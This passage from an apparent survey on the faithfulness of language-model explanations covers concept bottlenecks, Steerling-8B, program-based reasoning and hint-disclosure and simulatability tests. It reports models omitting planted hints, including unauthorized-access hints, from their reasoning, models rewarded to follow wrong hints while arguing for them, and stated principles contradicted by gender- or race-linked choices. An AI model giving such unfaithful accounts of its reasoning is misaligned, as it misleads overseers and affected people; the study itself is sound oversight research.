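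A text can also carry information that its author was supposed to withhold. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight language models had to keep a value secret, and a decoder tried to recover it from text that never stated it. The models that avoided the value most strongly also leaked the most, because the avoidance was a clue. The rank correlation was 0.95, though most of it comes from the gap between three leaky models and the rest. The result suggests that a rationale might still reveal a person's religion even if its writer was told to leave it out, although the texts in the study were not rationales.

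*RORA* (2024) looks for leaks by training a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone, then measuring which words that model relies on across the whole dataset. The model is deliberately small so that it should be unable to learn the actual reasoning, and the words it uses are therefore probably shortcuts, such as a phrase that restates the verdict. This method would probably also detect the "The" and "This" code, which depends on a single word, but it might miss a code spread over the phrasing of whole paragraphs.

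*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same idea to images by having a text classifier read only a caption of each picture. To test whether the caption matters, the researchers took images from the 20 classes the system most often got wrong and added one concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, including from 60.6% to 72.8% on a dataset of flowers. So the classifier responds to the caption, but the added concept came from the correct class, so it was a strong hint. The gain also doesn't rule out that the original captions carried a code in addition to their ordinary meaning.

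### Concept bottlenecks

A list of scores leaves less room for wordplay than a sentence does. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first maps the input $x$ to scores $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for concepts that people have named. In the usual version, the output is a weighted sum of those scores:

$$\text{output} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, c_j .$$

Suppose a bank's model reads written applications, scores three concepts between 0 and 1, and refuses the loan if the total is above zero:

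| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Steady job | 0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Large existing debts | 0.4 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Constant | | | −0.8 |
| Total | | | **+0.5** |

The bank refuses. If a loan officer finds that the applicant always paid on time and sets the first score to 0, the total drops by exactly 1.8, to −1.3, and the bank approves. Researchers call such an edit an intervention. It works because the table is the calculation from the concept scores onward, though the table doesn't show how the network arrived at 0.9. A SHAP table looks similar, but subtracting one of its entries doesn't give the output for a changed applicant.

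The original design needs someone to label every training example for every concept. For text, even listing the concepts is hard, because useful concepts depend on the task and the context (*Gated Concept Adapters*, 2026). In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) automated both jobs. They had ChatGPT list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, which produced between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. An off-the-shelf model then scored how similar each text was to each concept, and a language model learned to reproduce the scores in a concept layer. A weighted sum of that layer gives the classification, and a penalty during training keeps most weights at zero.

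Between the scoring and the training, there is a correction step. If a concept belongs to a different class from the text's true label, the correction sets its score to zero. Accuracy depends heavily on it:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Concept bottleneck | Bottleneck without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
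| AGnews (news topics) | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

With the correction, the bottleneck barely reduces performance, but the scores no longer mean the same thing. When a positive review includes a complaint about the price, the training score for "overpriced" is zero, because "overpriced" is on the negative list. The network therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall", so the concept already partly includes the verdict it is supposed to explain.

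Removing a concept from the model gives some idea of how well its name fits. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of those reviews (79%) as clearly complaining about price. So the concept affects the output, mostly in reviews where the name fits. In the other 564, either the checking model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" score reflected something else.

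The paper also reports a human test of "contribution faithfulness", in which crowd workers compared explanations from two systems and preferred the concept bottleneck's. The test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the workers could not see how either system had reached its answer.

### Leakage through the scores

A concept score leaks when it contains information about the answer that the concept does not. Say the bank's model gives "missed payments" a score of 0.90 for an applicant from a wealthy postcode and 0.97 for one with the same payment history from a poor postcode. The loan officer would interpret both as "has missed payments". At a weight of 2.0, the gap adds 0.14 to the total, which is enough to change the decision in a close case. In a model with hundreds of concepts, such hidden differences can add up to much more.

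*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by asking how accurate the best possible classifier would be if it had only the true concept labels:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\; 0).$$

Suppose predictions based only on true answers about payments, job and debts could be at most 85% accurate. If the model reaches 90%, the extra 5 points must come from other information. High accuracy in a concept bottleneck can therefore be a sign that the model is using more than the concepts it reports.

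Another test, from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the scores that link pictures to concepts, so that the concept names no longer mean anything. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on a dataset with ten classes. Label-free concept bottlenecks, a design for images that needs no human concept labels, leaked a lot of class information. Their output layer could still predict the class from fine differences in the scores. The text models of Sun and colleagues also learn continuous scores for machine-written concepts, so they may leak in the same way.

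Leakage also undermines interventions. When a loan officer corrects a concept, a plain "yes" or "no" replaces a score such as 0.97, which erases any other information the score contained. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this by intervening on several model designs, using a synthetic dataset of robots. In some of these interventions, the researchers put the model's own answers back in instead of correcting the concepts, which should change nothing.

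| Design | Change in accuracy with the model's own answers | Change with the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Concept embedding model | −16.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | −15.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | −11.2 points | −1.6 points |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector. An intervention replaces that vector with a standard one meaning "present" or "absent", and the 16-point loss suggests that the original held a good deal of information besides whether the concept was present. The standard bottleneck worked as intended with an ideal list of concepts. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the list, putting in the true answers lowered accuracy about as much as putting in the model's own answers, so human corrections did not help.

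One problem is that names and labels from a language model can be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how reliable each machine-written label is and takes this into account in training. A direct way to check a name is to change the input and watch the score. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition of an interpretable model. Enlarging the apple in a picture, for example, has to raise the score for "size". For the bank, an extra missed payment should raise the "missed payments" score, and a different postcode should not change it.

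### Side channels and Steerling-8B

A model restricted to a fixed list of concepts can't use information the list leaves out, which limits its accuracy. One common remedy is a side channel, a connection that carries other information from the input straight to the output. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists side channels among the proposed remedies for leakage, because a model with another route for extra information is less likely to encode it in the concept scores. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts the side channel as a form of leakage. In the extreme case, the output depends entirely on the side channel and the concept scores have no effect on it.

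A side channel seems hard to avoid in a model that writes text, because no list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues also built a text generator, with a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer. To keep the unnamed units from encoding the concepts, they trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in those units, and at the same time trained the units to make that classifier fail. They then set one concept to a high value, had the model write 100 tokens, and used another classifier to judge whether the text fitted the concept.

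| Dataset | Texts that fitted the concept | Without the training against the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2 concepts) | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp (2 concepts) | 95% | 69% |
| AGnews (4 concepts) | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (14 concepts) | 76% | 21% |

Without the extra training, the concept layer still detected the right concept in 94 to 99% of texts, but turning a concept up had much less effect on what the model wrote. So a concept can be present and correctly labeled even when the output depends mostly on something else.

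These generators had between 2 and 14 concepts. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has about 33,000. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest public language model that is interpretable by design. It is an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model, trained from scratch to fill in masked tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into the final list of concepts, and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text.

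Before the model chooses a token, it rebuilds its last activation as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. The score for a possible token $y$ is then

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i a_i\,(v_i \cdot u_y) \;+\; r \cdot u_y ,$$

where $a_i$ is how active concept $i$ is, $v_i$ is its vector, $u_y$ is the output vector for the token, and $r$ is the remainder, or residual. Each term in the sum is the exact contribution of one concept. Setting $a_i$ to zero removes it.

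Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts, and that dropping the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 84% covers both the model's 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 "discovered" ones that it formed on its own. Someone still has to work out afterward what a discovered concept stands for, much as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version without a residual, in which training pushed the unlabeled concepts to reproduce whatever the labeled ones had left out. Every prediction did go through concepts, as the company stated, but these included the unlabeled concepts that carried the left-out information.

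Interpretability appears to reduce ability only modestly. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effect of interpretability with the effect of less training. Their smaller experiments separate the two better by training models with and without the concept module. The module caused a small loss that stayed constant with scale, and the larger models also detected concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

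Barbiero and colleagues hold that a model's concepts should determine its output, a standard that any model with an open residual fails to meet. They argue that a better design can protect the interpretable part from the residual, and that their language models match equivalent opaque ones.

Even a perfect bottleneck would explain only the last step. In Steerling-8B, dozens of ordinary network layers compute how active each concept is, and Ismail and colleagues use a feature attribution method to explain that part. If the model refused a loan and the leading concept was "credit risk", the applicant would still want to know what in the application had activated that concept.

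### Letting a program compute the answer

A language model can also write its reasoning as a program that other software runs to get the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought* (2023) proposed a two-stage version of this, summarized in *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024). The language model first translates the question into a formal language, such as Python, Datalog for logical rules, or PDDL for planning. Ordinary software then runs the translation. *Logic-LM* (2023) works similarly for logic puzzles and adds a last stage that turns the software's result back into prose.

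For a loan application, the translation might look like this:

```
monthly_debt = 1200
monthly_income = 2900
limit = 0.40
refuse = monthly_debt / monthly_income > limit
```

The ratio is 0.41, so the program returns a refusal. At this stage the stated reason is the real one, because the program produced the answer and anyone can run it again. Changing the income to 3,100 gives an approval, and no sentence about religion can affect the result while the program runs.

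*Logic-LM* guarantees that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". But a language model chose the number 0.40, and the program doesn't record why. A model with the bias that Claude Sonnet 4 showed in the paired loan applications could write a limit of 0.40 into one program and 0.45 into the other. Both programs would run correctly, even though the model had introduced bias when translating the applications into code.

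Still, inconsistent standards are much easier to catch in programs than in prose. If two programs use different limits, a simple comparison will find the line where they differ, but the same ratio can be given different weight in two paragraphs without any sentence being false. The bank could also write the rules itself and have the language model fill in only the facts, such as the monthly debt, each of which can be checked against the application. This is close to MYCIN's hand-coded rules and has the same drawback, that someone has to be able to write the rules down. It works much better for a debt limit or a tax calculation than for judging whether a post counts as hate speech.

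The final prose also needs checking. *Logic-LM* allows either fixed rules or a language model to put the result into words, and a language model doing this can make the same errors as any other narrator.

Formal notation alone doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the explanation. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) prompts a model to define predicates and variables, translate the question into symbols, and then solve it step by step without an outside program. This may well improve accuracy, but the symbols are still a chain of thought, and the model can give a final answer that they don't support.

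### Explanations that pass a proof checker

Software can also check an explanation that already exists. Explanation-Refiner, the system in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), does this with Isabelle, a program that verifies formal proofs. For example, the explanation "Playing an instrument on stage is performing music" is meant to show that "A man is performing music" follows from "A man plays a guitar on stage". A language model translates all three sentences into logic, and Isabelle tries to derive the conclusion. The proof fails because the explanation leaves out the fact that a guitar is an instrument. The system reports where the proof failed, the language model adds the missing fact, and the process repeats until the proof succeeds.

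All the language models in the study ended up with more valid explanations than they had started with. Many early failures came from the models' syntax errors in the formal language, which kept the prover from attempting a proof, and not from the explanations themselves. Longer explanations were much harder to repair. On WorldTree, a set of science questions, three of the models could repair only 3 to 5% of them. A successor, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), analyzes the grammar of each sentence before translating it. On another set of science questions, this cut the average number of rounds from 4.31 to 3.0. Newer models probably make even fewer translation errors.

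A finished proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises as the language model translated them, but not that the premises are true. For example, this argument is valid, but its first premise is false: "Anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income will default; this applicant's debts are 41% of income; so this applicant will default." A loop that lets a language model add premises until the proof works could produce this kind of argument.

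A valid explanation can also be unfaithful. If a model answered "contradiction" because of a telltale word such as "nobody", another model could still write a good explanation of the contradiction that passes every check but has nothing to do with how the first model reached its answer. Revision can even make the explanation less faithful, because each round changes the text to satisfy the prover while the answer, and whatever produced it, stays the same.

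Formal text is part of the computation when a solver derives the answer from it, as in *Logic-LM*. If the text is instead written for an answer that already exists, a prover that checks it is verifying an argument for that answer. A sound argument may be all that a student needs for a science question. But an applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan needs to know what the model did, and a proof that the refusal was justified doesn't show that.

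## Do a model's explanations of itself predict what it does?

When a language model decides on a loan and also writes the letter to the applicant, there is no SHAP table or program to compare the letter with. An outsider can still change the application, resubmit it, and check whether the new decision is consistent with the letter. Some researchers plant a hint that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Others measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs. The results seem to conflict, because models often leave out hints that changed their answers, yet their explanations contain information about how they will answer similar inputs.

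### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues systematically changed the models' answers, and that the chains of thought never mentioned the cues.

A typical version starts with a question that the model answers correctly. The researcher asks it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the added line very probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *CRoS* (2026) computes the score this way:

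$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\#\{\text{model switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint}\}}{\#\{\text{model switched to the hinted answer}\}}$$

It also uses open-ended questions, because a model choosing among four options can land on the hinted one by chance.

In April 2025, Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including one that offered an answer obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

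When Anthropic rewarded Claude for solving hard math and coding problems, Claude began to disclose its use of hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for picking the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their chains of thought. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

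These were multiple-choice quizzes, easy enough that the models did not need to reason in writing. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down the information it uses, which would make omissions rarer.

### What counts as a mention

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 score. The new hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the hosted version of R1 may have changed, so we can't tell from these two scores whether models have become more likely to disclose hints.

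The scoring method alone can change the result. Young scored the same chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program first searched for keywords such as "professor", and three language models voted on the texts that had no match.

| Hint | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
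| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Models apparently often mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of their own analysis, which counts as disclosure under some definitions but not others.

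It also matters which part of the output the reader sees. A keyword search by Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. A keyword match is weak evidence of an honest admission, and final answers are short, which leaves less room to mention the hint. Still, an applicant who receives only the bank's letter would miss most of what the reasoning contains.

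*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar result for commercial models on medical questions. Wrong hints made Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini switch to the hinted answer in 72 to 82% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

A high disclosure rate can also mislead, because it leaves out the cases where a hint made no difference. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) included such cases in *Would this change your answer?* They took posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, added the user's own opinion to each post, and asked Qwen3.5-397B for a verdict. The opinion changed the verdict in half of the test cases and made no difference in the other half. When they asked Qwen to explain its verdicts, it never named the user's opinion as a reason. They also asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to explain Qwen's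 verdicts, and it named the user's opinion as the reason every time. Opus's disclosure rate would be 100%, even though its explanations were wrong in half the cases.

A cue can also change an explanation while the verdict stays the same. Disclosure rates don't measure this because they include only cases where the answer switched. To look for such shifts, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (*Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026) had language models compare pairs of summaries and changed only the labels identifying which summary came from a language model. Both the verdicts and the explanations moved substantially toward the labels.

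### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so one that omits the hint can still be right about what it includes.

To separate the two, they sampled many chains of thought for each question. If a model omits the hint only because it is selective, more samples should eventually include it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples. Chains of thought hardly ever mentioned hints in metadata, or in black squares that marked an answer, however many were sampled.

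A model that mentions the hint in only about 13% of its answers has a roughly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries, so the 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The experiment does show that the model can mention a professor's opinion, which is useful for anyone who wants to train it to do so more often. But a loan applicant gets only one letter, and if a cause is left out, the applicant won't learn of it, whatever the reason for the omission.

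Zaman and Srivastava also took the chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so those chains of thought contributed to the answer. Their content may still be inaccurate, since a misleading argument can also move a model toward an answer.

Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection, which they call the vanishing signal problem. A hint test can score only the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and these become rarer as models get better at ignoring misleading hints. Tests that look for reasoning errors have the same problem, because better models make fewer errors. Mayne and colleagues quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which its developer says it has no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

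The evidence is mixed on whether wrong hints still sway strong models. Qwen3.5-397B so rarely settled on a wrong answer that Karvonen and colleagues had to let some hints point to the right one. In the medical study, however, commercial models still followed most wrong hints. Wrong hints seem to be losing their effect first on standard exam questions, where strong models have little doubt about the answer.

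### Editing the input

A model that resists misleading hints should still change its answer when the relevant facts change. Many tests therefore edit the facts, but the choice of edit matters a lot.

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed a simple version that inserts a random word before a verb or an adjective. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the new word. In a loan application, this might produce "The applicant wants a purple large loan." If the model now refuses the loan, a letter that doesn't mention "purple" would fail the test, but that would reveal little about how the model treats missed payments or debt. Mayne and colleagues object that inserted words are often unimportant, that they can make the text incoherent, and that inserting one word at a time can't reveal how several facts interact. In the earlier SHAP example, a large loan counted for more when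 the applicant had also missed payments, and a test that never changes both would miss this.

Editing whole concepts is more meaningful but can create impossible cases, and a model's answers about those are poor evidence of how it treats real ones. When Mayne and colleagues tried an existing method of this kind, it produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at or after 40, and an executive on an entry-level salary.

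Edits can also change the original question too much. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, an observer has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which was not relevant to the original explanation.

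Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by taking the altered inputs from the same dataset as the original. For each person, they look for other records that differ in at most two features. These records contain combinations of features that occur in the data, and they are similar enough to the original that its explanation should still apply.

### Normalized simulatability gain

In the test, one model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, gets the question, the answer and a description of a similar patient, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model about the second patient and check both predictions.

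Simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement that was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. Then

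$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.79 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{0.09}{0.30} = 0.30 .$$

The explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. The same nine-point rise would have removed 90% of the errors if accuracy had started at 90%. An NSG of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

### What 18 models' explanations were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of questions drawn from seven datasets. Six of the datasets were tables on subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income and whether an employee will leave a company, which they turned into short descriptions. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five other language models served as predictors, and the figures below are averages over these five predictors.

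| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior, with gains from 11 to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B had the highest score, although it was right only about 53% of the time on the six tasks with a known answer. Explanations can therefore be informative even when a model makes poor decisions, which is useful for oversight.

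The gain depends on which model is predicting. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a weaker predictor, from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. Without explanations, the predictors also expected too many changes. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a new answer in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. Explanations may help partly by making the first answer look well supported, whatever reasons they give.

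Gains varied even more by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from several small models made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

### Highly misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6 to 9% for the newest commercial ones. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so the explanation may not have caused every one of these errors.

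In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than actively swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same switch. Both models chose the option that killed the men each time, but anyone who believed their stated principle would have predicted that they would continue in the second version too.

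Another case resembles the loan decisions that depended on a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 a year, and cited her occupation as the main reason. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education, it predicted $50,000 or less. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both differed between the two women, comparing them can't show which one affected the prediction.

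But such cases were not typical. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same, but they were 1.6 times as common when education changed. This seems to reflect the models' difficulty in describing how they weigh complicated, relevant facts more than an effort to hide bias, though a small number of biased decisions might not show up in an average over thousands of pairs.

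### Someone else's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if the explanation has no special connection to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by another family's model that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
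| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, predictors anticipated a model's answers better from its own explanations than from another model's, even when the other model was stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, and Claude emphasized her low salary for someone of her age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors anticipated these answers correctly when they read the model's own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

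Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, but the other model had explained its own answer and had never tried to work out how the first model decides. A model that generally treats short tenure as important will tend both to decide on that basis and to write about it, even if it has no access to its own computation. A fairer comparison would use an outside model that had studied many of the first model's decisions. Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison closer to this. They trained a model and an outside model on the same record of the model's behavior, and the model predicted itself no better than the outside model did.

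Another model's explanation gave predictors 88 to 95% of the gain they got from the model's own explanation, depending on the model family. Most of what helped them was reasoning about the task that a different model could also have written.

### Chains of thought, highlighted sentences and fluent prose

Hong and Roth (2026) compared different kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small language models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5-mini had to predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. Some questions had no answer in the text, so GPT-5-mini also had to predict when a model would decline to answer.

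The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, either as a chain of thought before the answer or as a short justification after it. The rest were based on an attribution method, which removed or changed parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the answer. A fixed template then quoted the most influential sentence or word, or GPT-4o-mini rewrote the result as fluent prose.

| Explanation | Average gain in exactly correct predictions |
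|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +21.5 points |
| Most important sentence, quoted in a template | +13.8 points |
| Most important sentence and words, in a template | +8.6 points |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.5 points |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +2.1 points |
| Most important word, in a template | −0.3 points |

Chains of thought helped most, and single words did not help. Templates helped several times as much as fluent prose. This matters for narrators, because the model that rewrote the explanations as prose worked from the same kind of attribution output as the templates. One likely reason for the difference is that the templates quoted the passage word for word, while the rewriting model condensed it.

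Chains of thought may have an advantage partly because they leak the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought includes the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. This almost reveals that the model would decline to answer, which GPT-5-mini correctly predicted.

Much of the gain also carried over to other models. Llama's chains of thought raised the rate of exact predictions by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model. This agrees with the results for swapped explanations in the larger study.

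The two studies' findings on chains of thought conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user were more useful than their chains of thought. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the important facts may have been harder to find in the chains of thought. Mayne and colleagues' prompts also asked for a detailed assessment listing the most important factors, while Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification. No format seems to be best in general. Both studies used language models as predictors, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives people the same task.

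### Explanations of odd behavior

A description of a patient or an employee lists about ten features, so an explanation only has to pick out the right ones, but ordinary conversations with a language model have no such list. Karvonen and colleagues sampled responses to thousands of real user prompts and had a language model look for unexpected behavior, then edit the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating model renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce.

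For behavior like this, the self-explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of the five predictors tested, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that earlier results may have been positive because the tasks were different. People rarely need an explanation when a model predicts diabetes from high glucose. They are more likely to ask for one when a model does something strange, but the explanations were least useful in those cases.

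Sometimes the model's stated reason was wrong. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought said that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Disclosure and prediction

A model can have both a low disclosure rate and a positive simulatability gain. Suppose a bank's language model decides 95 of every 100 applications on the debt-to-income ratio, and in the other five a sentence about religion changes the decision. Its letters always cite the ratio and never mention religion. A reader who trusts the letters will predict 95 decisions correctly, so the simulatability gain may well be high even though the disclosure rate for religion is zero.

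Conversely, a model might write "I chose C because a professor recommended it" whenever a professor's opinion changes its answer. That explanation fully discloses the influence, but a reader couldn't use it to predict how the model would answer a related question without a professor's opinion.

The difference lies mainly in which changes to the input a test includes. Mayne and colleagues point out that the hint test compares each question with only one altered version, which adds or removes the hint. It therefore finds only the influence that someone thought to plant. Their own test averages over the kinds of variation common in the data, so a rare but serious influence barely affects the result. A bank that wants to know whether its letters hide discrimination should therefore test pairs of applications that differ in religion, race or postcode, and report those results separately, because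 a good average across other changes would not show whether the letters hide discrimination.

### What behavior leaves open

Even perfect predictions would not prove that an explanation is faithful, because two models can make the same decisions in different ways. For example, one loan model might divide the applicant's debts by their income and refuse anyone above 40%. Another might have memorized a huge number of decisions made under that rule and copy the one for the most similar applicant. If the two always agree, the explanation "we refused because your debts exceed 40% of your income" predicts both equally well, but it describes only how the first one decides.

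The swapped explanations show that this happens in practice. They came from models that had no part in producing the answer, so they could describe the process behind it only by coincidence. They still produced most of the gain. Hong and Roth likewise caution that an explanation can improve predictions and still differ from what the model's algorithm does.

For many purposes, an explanation only needs to predict the model's decisions. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision needs a letter that predicts this correctly, and how the model calculates its answer hardly matters. The calculation matters more when an applicant is unlike any in the test, because the two loan models could then give different answers. To find out which model the bank has, someone would have to look inside it for traces of the ratio, or of a cue that the letter left out, because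 more questions about familiar applicants would not distinguish the two.

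## Can a language model describe what parts of a network do?

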